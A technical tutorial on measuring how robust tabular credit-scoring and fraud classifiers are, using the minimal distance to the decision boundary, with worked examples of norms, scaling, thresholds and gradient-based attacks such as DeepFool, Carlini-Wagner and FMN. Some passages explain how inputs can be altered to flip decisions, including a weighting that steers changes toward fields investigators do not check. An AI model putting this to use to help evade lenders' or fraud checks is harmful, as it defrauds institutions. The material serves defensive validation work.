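# Measuring the robustness of tabular classifiers by distance to the decision boundary

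## What the distance measures and which way an estimate can err

A tabular classifier is a model that assigns a row of a table to a class. Lenders use such models to accept or reject loan applications, and card issuers use them to decide which transactions to block. In a loan model, each row, or record, holds an application's features, such as income, existing debt, the amount requested and years in the current job. The model turns these into a score, and the lender compares it with a decision threshold, the value at which the decision changes from accept to reject. The decision boundary is the set of all possible inputs whose score equals the threshold. With two features, the boundary is a line or curve on a plane, with accepted applications on one side and rejected ones on the other. With thirty features, nobody can draw the boundary, but we can still ask how far a given application lies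 from it.

The distance from an input to the decision boundary is one measure of robustness. If a lender's model rejects an application but would have accepted it after a trivial change to the stated income, the application is close to the boundary and the decision is not robust. Averaging the distance over many applications gives a robustness score for the model.

Lenders have practical reasons to want this number. Applicants supply much of the information in an online application, and *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) describes applicants who alter self-reported inputs to secure a favourable decision. Even small alterations can matter if they exploit the position of the boundary. Fraud teams have the same worry about people who adjust a transaction until it passes. Lenders also have a regulatory reason, because the European Union's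 AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk. *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) points out that under Article 15 of the Act, high-risk systems will have to meet certain levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but there are still no standard methods for measuring robustness.

### The minimal distance and its average

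Write x for a record, D(x) for the model's decision on it, and δ for a change, that is, a list of amounts to add to the features. The changed record x + δ is a flip if the model gives it the other decision. The minimal distance is the size of the smallest permitted change that produces a flip:

r(x) = min ‖δ‖ over all permitted δ with D(x + δ) ≠ D(x)

The double bars stand for a norm, which combines changes in several features into a single size. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines a classifier's robustness as the average distance, which is the mean of r(x) over a population of records.

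This definition concerns changes of decision, whether or not the original decision was right, so it needs no true labels. That is convenient in credit, where a lender learns only after months or years whether a loan went bad, and never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. For the same reason, a large distance is no evidence of a good model. A model that accepts everybody has no boundary, so no change can flip its decision. Fawzi and colleagues contrast their definition with an earlier one by Szegedy and colleagues, which averages the smallest change needed to *misclassify* each input. A record the model already gets wrong contributes zero to that average, so the earlier measure is always equal to or lower than theirs. The average distance depends on every record, whereas the margin of a support vector machine is the smallest distance over the training points, so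 a single record determines it.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) popularised a normalised variant that is at least as well known as the plain average. It divides each distance by the length of the input before averaging. For a photograph, this gives the change as a fraction of the image, but it is much less natural for a table. Once an analyst has standardised the features, so that zero means average and one unit means one standard deviation, the length of a record is just its distance from the average applicant. Two applications that both lie 1.5 from the boundary would score 3.0 and 0.5 if their lengths were 0.5 and 3, a difference unrelated to how easily the decision flips. The plain average is therefore the better default for tabular data.

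### Norms, and a linear model worked by hand

Four norms are in common use. L0 counts the changed features, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is the straight-line length of the change, and L-infinity is the size of the largest single change. All but L0 come from one formula, which *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) gives as the p-th root of the sum of the absolute changes, each raised to the power p. An applicant who lies a little on every line of a form makes a change that is small in L-infinity, while one who tells a single large lie makes a change that is small in L0.

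Researchers have not agreed on which of these measures to use for tables. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences on tabular models, uses L2 but says there is no clear reason to prefer one measure, since nobody had tested the alternatives against human judgment. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) reports both L2 and L-infinity, along with the number of changed features. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) departs further, arguing that the primary constraint should be what the change costs the adversary, ahead of similarity. Its toy example is a fraud detector with two inputs, the transaction amount and the device used, and it is hard to see why a one-unit change in amount should count the same as a one-unit change in device.

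A linear model shows how much the choice of distance measure affects the result. Its score is the logit of default, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of default, and it uses two standardised features, existing debt with weight 0.8 and income with weight −0.6. The lender rejects an application because its logit is 1.5 above the threshold. The distance to the decision boundary is the smallest change in the two features that would lead the lender to accept it.

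Each unit less of debt lowers the logit by 0.8, and each unit more of income lowers it by 0.6. The logit must fall by 1.5 to reach the boundary. L1 adds the sizes of the two changes, so the smallest total comes from changing only debt, which has the larger effect per unit, and the distance is 1.5/0.8 = 1.88. L-infinity counts only the larger change, so both features can change by the same amount without adding to the distance. Together they lower the logit by 1.4 per unit, and the distance is 1.5/1.4 = 1.07. In L2, the shortest route to the boundary changes the features in proportion to their weights. The weight vector has length √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1, so the distance is 1.5, with debt down 1.2 and income up 0.9.

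| Change to the application | Size in L1 | Size in L2 | Size in L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt −1.88, income unchanged | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Debt −1.20, income +0.90 | 2.10 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Debt −1.07, income +1.07 | 2.14 | 1.52 | 1.07 |

The change in each row moves the same application to the same threshold, though crossing it takes a slightly larger change. Each row has the smallest value in exactly one column. The L0 distance is 1 because changing debt alone is enough to reach the threshold.

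The general formula, which Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove for every p from one to infinity, is

r(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here f(x) is the logit minus its value at the threshold, w is the list of weights, and the norm with index q is the *dual* of the norm that measures the change in the input. L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other. The numerator is how much the score must change to reach the threshold, and the denominator is the most the score can change per unit of change in the input.

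By Hölder's inequality, a change δ can move a linear score by at most ‖w‖_q times ‖δ‖_p. A flip has to move the score by at least |f(x)|, so its size must be at least |f(x)|/‖w‖_q, and the changes in the table reach this minimum. Franceschi and colleagues give a geometric argument, inflating a ball around the record until it touches the boundary. In L-infinity the ball is a cube and touches at a corner, where every feature has moved by the same amount. In L1 it touches at a tip, where only one feature has moved. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) also gives the coordinates of the touching point, a result it credits to Melachrinoudis (1997).

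The gap between the score and the threshold differs from the distance because it depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling the weights, the intercept and the threshold leaves every decision unchanged but increases the gap in the example from 1.5 to 3. The distance stays the same because the denominator in the formula also doubles. Within a single linear model, sorting records by distance gives the same order as sorting them by the gap, so the distance adds little to what the score already shows about individual records. It is more useful for neural networks and tree ensembles, where the boundary bends and an analyst has to search for the nearest point where the decision changes.

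### Deliberate manipulation and ordinary error

The minimal distance measures robustness in the worst case, because it is the size of the smallest change to an input that alters the classifier's decision. Typing mistakes, stale bureau data and rounding are not chosen to alter the decision, so a model can withstand many such errors and still be easy to manipulate.

Suppose a linear model has 100 standardised features and a weight vector of length 1, and an application lies 1.5 from the threshold. If every feature has an independent normal error with standard deviation 0.5, the errors together typically have length 0.5 × √100 = 5, more than three times the minimal distance. But nearly all of this error is in directions that do not affect the score, so the score's standard deviation is only 0.5 and the errors flip the decision about once in 740 tries. An applicant who knows the weights can always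 flip it with an L2 change of just over 1.5.

Fawzi and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear classifiers, robustness to random noise exceeds robustness to aimed changes by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of features. Franceschci and colleagues extend this to boundaries that are roughly flat near the data, and find that the prediction holds up on large image classifiers. The two properties can even rank models in opposite orders. Baluta and colleagues draw a pair of classifiers in which the one with the larger minimal distance also has more flips among the points around the record, so it is safer against an attacker but worse against noise. Improving one property may also do little for the other. When Niewzwaag and colleagues trained credit models on records altered by gradient-based attacks (algorithms that follow the slope of the model's output to find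 a flip), the added robustness carried over well to other attacks of that kind but only weakly to random corruption of the inputs. A validator who wants to know how data quality affects decisions should add realistic errors and count the changed decisions, because the minimal distance does not measure this.

### Distance and robust accuracy

Most published evaluations report robust accuracy instead of distance. Robust accuracy is the share of records that the model still classifies correctly under every change up to a fixed maximum size ε, called the budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, express it in terms of the minimal distance, as the share of records whose smallest misclassifying change is larger than ε. *TabAttackBench* (2025) observes that existing benchmarks concentrate on how often attacks succeed, and adds measures of how far and in how many features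 the altered record differs from the original.

Robust accuracy at a single budget discards much of the information about distance. Siedel and colleagues imagine two models, one robust to just below the budget on every input and the other not robust at all. If the budget is 0.5 standard deviations and every record lies 0.49 from the boundary under the first model and 0.01 under the second, both have a robust accuracy of zero, though flipping the first model's decisions takes 49 times the change. The average distance also loses information. A model with half its records at 0.1 and half at 1.9 has the same average as one with every record at 1.0, but a lender should much prefer the second. If all the original decisions are correct, their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.5 are 50% and 100%.

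The average distance to the boundary equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy against the budget, provided that a record the model already gets wrong is given distance zero. A record at distance 0.7, for example, counts as correct at every budget below 0.7 and at none above it, so it contributes 0.7 to the area before averaging. The curves of two models can cross, in which case their ranking depends on the budget chosen. When Scionis and colleagues moved the budget away from its customary value on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, 17 defended models shifted by five places or more in the L2 ranking.

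### Why a confirmed flip cannot understate the distance

For all but simple models, the minimal distance is unknown. An analyst has only a reported distance, usually the size of the smallest change an attack found that flips the prediction. Such a distance can overestimate the minimal distance but cannot underestimate it.

Let S be the set of all permitted changes that flip the decision on x. By definition, r(x) is the smallest size of any change in S. If an attack returns a permitted change, and the analyst scores the changed record with the model and sees the other decision, then that change is in S and its size is at least r(x). This holds however the attack works, so even a random search or a lucky guess gives an upper bound on r(x). The average of these bounds is also an upper bound on the average of r(x), provided both averages cover the same records. A *lower* bound, a size below which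 no flip exists, needs a different kind of argument, because failing to find a flip does not show that there is none.

A weak search overestimates the distance and makes the model look more robust than it is, which is the dangerous error for a lender. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the same trained networks with several methods. On a small network for handwritten digits, their own algorithm gave a normalised average distance of 0.20, an older optimisation method gave 0.25, and the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, gave 1.0. On GoogLeNet, a much larger image network, the single-step figure was about 25 times theirs (0.047 against 0.0019). Part of that gap arises because they gave the single-step method one step size for the whole test set, the smallest that misclassified 90% of it. None of the gap reflects a difference in robustness, because the networks were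 identical. Even 0.20 may be too high, because their algorithm is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the minimum distance.

The rule holds only when the flip and the minimum refer to the same thing in four respects:

- **The model.** This includes its preprocessing and its threshold. A flip on a neural network that imitates the lender's model proves nothing about the lender's model until someone scores the record there.
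- **The units.** A change in standard deviations and a minimum in euros are not comparable.
- **The norm.** The second change in the table measures 1.20 in L-infinity, which is below the L2 minimum of 1.50, and nothing has gone wrong.
- **The permitted changes.** If the applicant in the example can alter only income, the minimum rises to 1.5/0.6 = 2.5, and a flip of size 1.5 that also touches debt is no bound on it. The converse is harmless: a flip from a narrower set of changes is still an upper bound for a wider one.

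Reported distances are still sometimes too small, for four reasons. An analyst may apply the linear formula to a model with a curved boundary and get a distance without finding a change that flips the prediction. A search may stop just short of the threshold and report the size of a change that the model never scored. The flip may be genuine for the model but require an impossible record, such as an applicant with two marital statuses at once. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) note in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* that evaluations often count such invalid records. Or the analyst may average only over the records on which the attack succeeded. Each remaining distance is still an upper bound for its own record, but the average leaves out the records that were hardest to flip.

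## Set the units, the threshold and the records to test

Before running a search, a validator has to choose the units, the norm, the decision threshold and the records to average over. Each choice can change a model's score, and some can reverse the ranking of two models.

### Units

Incomes run to tens of thousands, while credit utilisation, the share of a credit limit that a borrower has used, usually lies between 0 and 1. An analyst has to put changes in the two on a common scale before combining them. Standardising divides each change by the feature's standard deviation. Min-max scaling, which *TabAttackBench* uses, divides it by the feature's range, the difference between its largest and smallest values in the data.

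Suppose income has a standard deviation of 20,000 and a range of 1,000,000, while utilisation has a standard deviation of 0.25 and a range of 1. Model A depends only on income, and its decision on one application flips when income changes by 20,000. Model B depends only on utilisation, and its decision flips when utilisation changes by 0.10.

| Model | Change that flips the decision | Standardised distance | Min-max distance |
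|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 in income | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.10 in utilisation | 0.4 | 0.10 |

A is 2.5 times as robust as B when distance is measured in standard deviations, but B is five times as robust as A after min-max scaling. The ranking reverses because a few very high earners stretch the range of income to 50 standard deviations, while the range of utilisation is only four.

Budgets have the same problem. *TabAttackBench* tests L-infinity budgets between 0.01 and 1 on numerical features scaled from 0 to 1. With the figures above, a budget of 0.3 lets income move by 300,000, or 15 standard deviations, but utilisation by only 1.2 standard deviations. A budget of 1 lets every numerical feature move anywhere in its range.

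Min-max scaling is also fragile. If incomes range from near zero to 1,000,000, one new applicant with an income of 2,000,000 doubles the range and halves every distance measured in income. In a file of 100,000 applications with an average income of 50,000, the same applicant raises the standard deviation by only about 5%. Standardising is therefore the better default, but it exaggerates changes to rare yes/no features. A feature that is true of 1% of applicants has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so switching it counts as ten standard deviations. Switching a feature that is true of half of them counts as only two, although rarity alone doesn't make a feature five times as hard to switch.

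Whatever the scale, its constants should come from one fixed reference file. If the validator recalculates them every quarter and the standard deviation of income rises to 25,000, model A's distance falls from 1.0 to 0.8. The models under comparison may use different preprocessing internally. The validator can convert their flips to common units afterwards, but running the search in the report's units is better. A converted flip is still an upper bound, but usually a looser one, because the nearest flip in one set of units may not be the nearest in another.

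### What each norm takes for granted

L0 counts every changed field equally, however large the change. That is plausible for forged documents, since overstating income by 20,000 on a payslip takes hardly more work than overstating it by 2,000. L1 suits changes whose expense grows with the amount and adds up across fields, as when an applicant pays down several debts. L-infinity suits a lender that checks each stated figure but ignores discrepancies below a tolerance, because it counts altering thirty fields by 0.1 the same as altering one by 0.1. L2 is harder to match to the effort or expense of a change, or to how visible it is. It penalises one large change more than several small ones with the same total, and it is used mainly by convention.

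All four count an increase and a decrease of the same size equally, but *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* allows them to have different costs.

Categorical fields are harder to handle than numerical ones. Most models receive them through one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. An applicant who falsely reports "self-employed" instead of "employed" changes two columns, so one false answer has size 2 in L0 and L1, 1.41 in L2 and 1 in L-infinity. If the numerical features run from 0 to 1, that change is larger in L2 than moving income from the lowest value in the data to the highest.

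A distance budget can prevent an attack from changing categorical features. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* tested four attacks on three datasets with numerical and categorical features, and the attacks changed almost only the numerical ones. Two of them, the fast gradient sign method and its multi-step successor, projected gradient descent, had an L-infinity budget of 0.3. That budget lets an attack lower the active one-hot column from 1 to 0.7 and raise the others from 0 to 0.3, so the original category still has the highest value. These two attacks therefore could not have changed a category, however much the model relied on it.

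The simplest fix is to multiply the one-hot columns by 1/2 in L1 or by 1/√2 in L2, so that changing one category has a distance of 1. Numbering the categories instead is worse, because a switch from category 1 to category 5 then counts four times as much as a switch from 1 to 2. Another option is Gower's distance, which divides the difference in each numerical field by that field's range, scores each categorical field 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and averages over the fields.

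AURORA, a testing tool by Silva and colleagues, measures distance by adding a scaled Euclidean distance for the numerical fields to the number of one-hot columns that change, so each switch of category counts as 2. It penalises flips whose distance exceeds a plausibility limit, which is twice the number of categorical fields plus the sum of the absolute medians of the numerical fields. The limit is generous, since a change that switches every categorical field but no numerical field stays within it.

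### Weighting the fields

Scaling is already a form of weighting, because dividing income by 20,000 affects how much a change in income counts toward the distance. An analyst can also multiply each scaled change by a weight before taking the norm. In the linear example of the previous section, the score had coefficients of 0.8 for debt and −0.6 for income, and the application lay 1.5 from the boundary in L2. Suppose the lender verifies income, and the validator decides that a change in income should count double. This is equivalent to halving the income coefficient, so the distance becomes 1.5/√(0.8² + 0.3²) = 1.76. The smallest change that flips the decision is now mostly in debt, which falls by 1.64 while income rises by 0.31.

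The difficulty is choosing the weights. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) uses a weighted norm to measure how perceptible a change is. Its attack, LowProFool, weights each numerical feature by the strength of its correlation with the outcome, on the assumption that people look most closely at the informative fields. The paper also compares the size of the change with the distance from a record to its nearest neighbour in the data, which is a useful comparison for any norm. A distance of 0.4 is easier to interpret when the reader knows that the typical applicant's nearest neighbour is 0.9 away. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and Melis, 2021) uses both the importance of features and the correlations between them to set the sizes of the changes used to train models, including one for credit risk.

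An early attempt at a norm for fraud checks came from Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*. They wanted changes that a human investigator would miss, so they multiplied the change in each field by

αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − v) + hv]

before taking an ordinary norm. Here h is 1 if investigators check the field and 0 if they don't, v is the field's importance to the model, and α and β are constants between 0 and 1. With both constants at 0.5, a checked field of importance 0.9 gets a weight of 0.95, and an unchecked field of the same importance gets 0.05. The search is therefore drawn to fields that sway the model and that nobody looks at.

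They tested the norm on German Credit, a public set of 1,000 loan applications with 20 fields, and assumed that investigators check ten of those fields. Their model was an ensemble of boosted decision trees. They ran three attacks, which need only the model's outputs, on the 82 risky applications in the test set that the model correctly rejected. All three attacks flipped the model's decision on every application, with or without the custom norm. The table gives the total number of checked fields that each attack changed across the 82 applications.

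| Attack | Standard norm | Custom norm | Custom norm, four fields locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 592 | 214 | 228 |
| HopSkipJump | 554 | 465 | 418 |
| ZOO | 159 | 133 | 153 |

The custom norm reduced the number of checked fields that the Boundary attack changed per application from about seven to fewer than three. It reduced the number by only 16% for the other two attacks, and ZOO with the standard norm changed fewer checked fields than Boundary with the custom norm. No investigators took part, so the experiment does not show that people would have missed the changes.

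The norm is a sensible guide for an attacker but a poor robustness score. An unchecked field with importance 1 gets a weight of zero, so changing it by any amount adds nothing to the measured distance. The weights also depend on the model through v, so a validator who used the norm to compare two models would measure distance differently for each. Weights based on the lender's own checking procedures, or on the money or effort a change requires from the applicant, do not depend on the model.

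Cartella and colleagues also used a stand-in model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, then submitted them to a fraud system in live use. The live system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and automatically accepted six. It did not automatically accept the other 38, so the size of each change does not bound the original transaction's distance to the live system's boundary.

### Other measures of how visible a change is

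*Investigating Imperceptibility* proposes four numerical measures, which *TabAttackBench* later adopted. Among these, proximity is the size of the change in an ordinary norm, and sparsity is the number of changed features. Sensitivity divides the change in each numerical feature by its standard deviation and adds the results, so it is the L1 norm in standardised units. Since *TabAttackBench* computes proximity on min-max scaled features, its proximity and sensitivity would rank the earlier models A and B in opposite orders.

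Deviation, the fourth, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between features. Suppose income and loan amount, both standardised, have a correlation of 0.8. Raising both by 1 gives a Mahalanobis distance of 1.05. Raising income by 1 and lowering the loan amount by 1 gives 3.16, because that combination is rarer, though both changes have an L2 length of 1.41. *TabAttackBench* counts a change as an outlier if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds a cut-off derived from the chi-squared distribution. For two features at the 5% level, the cut-off is 2.45. The benchmark's formula depends only on the change, not on the record's starting values, so an application that is already extreme can become more extreme without exceeding the cut-off.

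These measures can also disagree on real data. The figures below, from *Investigating Imperceptibility*, are averages for two attacks on the same logistic regression model for German Credit. The first attack is DeepFool, the greedy algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The second is the Carlini and Wagner attack, which minimises a weighted sum of the size of the change and a penalty for failing to flip the decision.

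| Measure | Carlini and Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| L-infinity | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Changed features | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Sensitivity | 1.07 | 0.98 |
| Deviation | 0.15 | 0.21 |

On average, Carlini and Wagner's attack makes smaller changes than DeepFool on two measures and larger changes on three. These averages include altered records that failed to flip the model's prediction, so they don't estimate how robust the model is. A validator should choose one measure for the search to minimise and use the others only to describe the flips it finds.

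### The threshold

Suppose the application in the linear example has a logit of 1.5, which corresponds to an estimated default probability of 0.82. The weight vector has length 1, so the L2 distance to the decision boundary is the gap between this logit and the logit of the threshold.

| Threshold (probability of default) | Threshold (logit) | Distance of the application |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.39 | 2.89 |
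| 0.5 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.11 |

The lender rejects the application at all three thresholds, but the application is 25 times as far from the boundary at the lowest threshold as at the highest. An accepted application gets farther from the boundary as the threshold rises. For example, an application with a logit of −2.5 is 1.11 from the boundary at a threshold of 0.2 and 3.89 from it at 0.8. A lender that raises its threshold to win more business therefore makes its remaining rejections easier to overturn and its existing acceptances harder to overturn.

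Two models with the same nominal threshold may also reject very different shares of applicants, so comparing their distances would partly compare lending policies. A fairer comparison uses the thresholds the lender would use in practice, or thresholds at which both models reject the same share.

Attack software often uses a default threshold of 0.5, which is usually wrong for fraud and credit work. Cartella and colleagues had tuned their threshold to 0.192 to catch more of the risky applications. When they ran the three attacks from a standard library unmodified, none of the 82 applications flipped, but all 82 did once they supplied the real threshold. The unmodified attacks had stopped once the score fell below 0.5, while the model still rejected the application. One application started with a score of 0.275, so software using 0.5 would have treated it as accepted before changing anything.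 Changing a single field, the status of the applicant's current account, lowered the score to 0.127 and flipped the decision.

Recording the sizes of those unfinished changes as distances would have made the model look less robust than it is. In the opposite direction, from accept to reject, the same mistake makes the distance too large, because the search continues past 0.192 to 0.5.

Cartella and colleagues rewrote the attacks to use the real threshold, including the function that ZOO minimises. If a model exposes its logit, subtracting the threshold's logit from it is easier. For a threshold of 0.192, this means adding 1.44 to the model's logit. A score of 0.5 then marks the true boundary, and the attack software needs no changes.

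The threshold also determines which records are available to attack. On the validation data, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.192 raised the share of risky applications the model caught from 38% to 95%. At a catch rate of 38%, the test set would have contained about 34 correctly rejected applications, those with the highest scores, instead of 82.

### The records

Fraud is rare, so an average over all transactions mostly reflects the legitimate ones. In the botnet dataset that *TabularBench* uses, only 0.7% of the records are malicious. Suppose the same share of transactions is fraudulent, and the average distance is 3.0 for legitimate transactions and 0.5 for fraudulent ones. The overall average is then 2.98. If a new version of the model halves the distance for fraud to 0.25, the overall average is still 2.98 to two decimals, although fraudsters now need only half the change to cross the boundary.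 If the new version also raises the distance for legitimate transactions to 3.1, the overall average rises to 3.08.

The remedy is to average the distances separately for each direction of flip. For fraud that the model blocks, the distance is how much a fraudster has to change to get a payment through. For legitimate payments that it lets through, the distance is how much a customer's behaviour can vary before the model blocks the card. A weighted average of the two measures neither. In credit, applicants have a reason to seek only the flip from reject to accept. *TabularBench* attacks only the class that matters in each of its tasks, such as malicious connections or rejected loans. A validator can do the same, testing every record in the rare class and adding a random sample of the common class if its distance is also of interest.

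The source of the records also matters. *TabularBench*'s credit data come from LendingClub, an American lending platform, and contain only approved loans. Loans that borrowers later failed to repay stand in for rejected applications. The data therefore leave out the people LendingClub turned away, who had the most reason to adjust their forms. A lender can include the rejected applications it has on file, because measuring the distance to the decision boundary doesn't require labels.

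A validator with labels also has to choose how to count the frauds that the model misses without any alteration. One convention gives them a distance of zero, since the fraudster has nothing to change. The other excludes them, as both *TabularBench* and Cartella and colleagues do by attacking only records that the model classifies correctly. Suppose there are 1,000 frauds. One model catches 900 of them, at an average distance of 1.0, and a second catches only the 500 most obvious, at an average distance of 1.5. The second model is ahead by 1.5 to 1.0 if the validator excludes the missed frauds, but the first is ahead by 0.90 to 0.75 if they count as zero.

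Counting missed frauds as zero suits the lender's question better, because missing the hard cases can't raise a model's average. But it combines detection and robustness in one number. If a report gives the average distance for caught frauds and the detection rate, the reader can multiply them to get the average with zeros.

### What to state in the report

A reported average distance should come with:

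- the version of the model, its preprocessing, and the threshold as a probability
- the method of scaling, its constants, and the data they came from
- the norm, any field weights, and the size given to a change of category
- the changes that the search was free to make
- the direction of the flip, with a separate average for each direction
- the source and dates of the records, the sampling method, and the number of records in each group
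- the treatment of records that the model already misclassifies, and their share of the group

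## Search for the nearest flip with gradients

A formula gives the minimal distance for a linear model, but a neural network's boundary is curved, so an analyst has to search for the nearest flip, usually using the gradient. The gradient lists how fast the model's output rises as each feature increases. These searches need a model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs, such as logistic regression or a neural network. Tree ensembles need other methods because their output changes in jumps, with a slope of zero between them.

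As before, f(x) is the logit minus its value at the threshold. The record is a rejected application, so f starts above zero, and a flip is any permitted change that makes f negative. For an accepted application, the same searches work on −f.

### Minimising distance or maximising loss

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that flips the decision:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) < 0

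A budget-bound attack fixes the largest permitted size, ε, and pushes the score as far as it can:

minimise f(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Most software describes budget-bound attacks as maximising the loss, which is the penalty for a wrong prediction that training tries to reduce.

The size of a budget-bound attack's change is a poor measure of the distance to the boundary, because the attack keeps going after it has crossed. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, the two attacks with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 made an average change of 0.30 for all 15 combinations of dataset and model. The average would have been 0.30 even if the boundary had been only 0.01 away. Minimum-norm attacks also have the advantage that a single run yields the robust accuracy at every budget (Pintor, Roli and colleagues, 2021, *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive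 Norm Constraints*).

### DeepFool: repeated linear steps

DeepFool is the simplest minimum-norm attack. It treats the model as linear around the current point, jumps to where that linear model would reach the threshold, and repeats:

x_{k+1} = x_k − f(x_k) ∇f(x_k) / ‖∇f(x_k)‖²

Here ∇f is the gradient and the norm is L2. Each jump has length |f|/‖∇f‖, which is the distance to the boundary for a linear model. If the model is linear, the first jump lands on the boundary.

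Suppose instead that the model is curved and has one feature, with f(x) = exp(−x) − 0.1, and that the search starts from x = 0. The true boundary is at x ≈ 2.303, where exp(−x) = 0.1.

| x | f(x) | Slope | Next jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | −1.000 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.307 | −0.407 | 0.75 |
| 1.65 | 0.091 | −0.191 | 0.48 |
| 2.13 | 0.019 | −0.119 | 0.16 |
| 2.29 | 0.001 | −0.101 | 0.01 |

The points approach the boundary but never cross it, because the curve flattens as x grows and its tangent at any point reaches zero before the curve does. An analyst who stops after four jumps and reports 2.29 therefore understates the distance, and the lender would still reject the application at that point. If the curve steepened instead, the jumps would land beyond the boundary and the reported distance would be too large.

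DeepFool fixes this by overshooting slightly, multiplying the total change by a little more than 1. *TabAttackBench* uses an overshoot of 2%, which moves the fourth point from 2.29 to 2.334, where f is −0.003 and the decision has flipped. The result is a valid upper bound, 1.4% above the minimum.

*Investigating Imperceptibility* uses an overshoot of one part in a million. In the example, this takes two more jumps and crosses the boundary by only 0.000002. If x were income with a standard deviation of 20,000 euros, the margin would be about 5 cents, and rounding to whole euros on an input form could remove it. A deployed model may also group values into bands or use different arithmetic from the analyst's copy. The analyst therefore has to move the last point clearly across the boundary, using values the production system accepts, and score it in that system before measuring the change.

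With many features, no amount of overshoot can correct for DeepFool's greedy search, which stops at the first crossing without checking whether another part of the boundary is closer.

The search should also work on the logit, not the probability. Suppose a linear model has a weight vector of length 1 and gives an application a logit of 5, where the threshold is 0. DeepFool's first jump on the logit is 5, which is the exact distance to the boundary. On the probability, the gap to the threshold is 0.493 and the slope is only 0.00665, so the first jump is 74. At a logit of 18, single-precision arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1, so the slope becomes zero and the search cannot start.

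### Carlini and Wagner: distance plus a penalty

The Carlini and Wagner attack, from 2017, uses gradient steps to minimise a weighted sum, which in L2 is

‖δ‖² + c · max(f(x + δ), 0)

The weight c sets how much a failure to flip matters compared with the size of the change. The application in the earlier linear example is 1.5 from the boundary, so moving it a distance d straight towards the boundary gives a total of d² + c(1.5 − d), which is smallest at d = c/2. With c = 2, the attack stops at d = 1.0, where the lender still rejects the application. Reaching the boundary requires a c of at least 3, or at least 6 for an application twice as far away.

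No single weight c suits every record, so the attack searches for one per record. It raises c after a failure, lowers it after a success and keeps the smallest change that flips the prediction. If c is too large, the gradient steps bounce back and forth across the boundary instead of settling on it.

This makes the attack slow and sensitive to its settings. Pintor and colleagues allowed nine weights with up to 250 gradient steps each. *TabAttackBench* allowed ten weights, starting from 0.001, with ten steps each. A search that multiplies the weight by ten after every failure passes 3 on its fifth attempt. One that doubles the weight reaches only 0.512 by its tenth attempt, which in the linear example flips only records within 0.26 of the boundary.

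### Fast minimum-norm: a radius that grows and shrinks

Pintor and colleagues' own attack, fast minimum-norm (FMN), needs no penalty weight. It limits the change to a radius ε and adjusts the radius as it goes. Each round has four steps:

1. **Set the radius.** If the current point is a flip, multiply ε by (1 − γ), and never let it exceed the smallest flip so far. If the current point is not a flip but an earlier one was, multiply ε by (1 + γ). If there has been no flip yet, set ε to ‖δ‖_p + f/‖∇f‖_q, the current size plus a linear estimate of the remaining distance.
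2. **Move.** Subtract α∇f/‖∇f‖₂ from δ, which is a step of length α in the direction that lowers f fastest.
3. **Project.** If δ is now larger than ε, bring it back. In L2 this means scaling it down to length ε, and in L-infinity it means trimming every feature's change to at most ε. Then clip any feature that has left its valid range.
4. **Reduce α and γ**, so that later rounds make finer adjustments.

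The linear example with debt and income shows why the radius helps. Suppose the search starts from a flip that lowers debt by 1.90 and leaves income unchanged. The table shows five rounds with γ fixed at 0.05 and α at 0.2.

| Round | Radius | Change in debt | Change in income | f | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.90 | −1.90 | 0 | −0.02 | Yes |
| 1 | 1.81 | −1.80 | +0.10 | −0.005 | Yes |
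| 2 | 1.71 | −1.70 | +0.20 | +0.02 | No |
| 3 | 1.80 | −1.78 | +0.30 | −0.10 | Yes |
| 4 | 1.71 | −1.67 | +0.36 | −0.06 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.62 | −1.57 | +0.41 | −0.01 | Yes |

Each round reduces the change in debt and increases the change in income. This moves the point along the boundary towards the true minimum distance of 1.50, where debt falls by 1.20 and income rises by 0.90, whereas DeepFool would have stopped at its first flip.

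FMN can also start from the record itself, but on the exponential example it then has the same problem as DeepFool. Until the search finds a flip, the linear estimate sets the radius, and in exact arithmetic the search approaches 2.303 without crossing it. Starting from a record on the other side of the boundary avoids this. Pintor and colleagues tested both starts. For the start on the other side, they first used ten bisection steps to move the point closer to the boundary.

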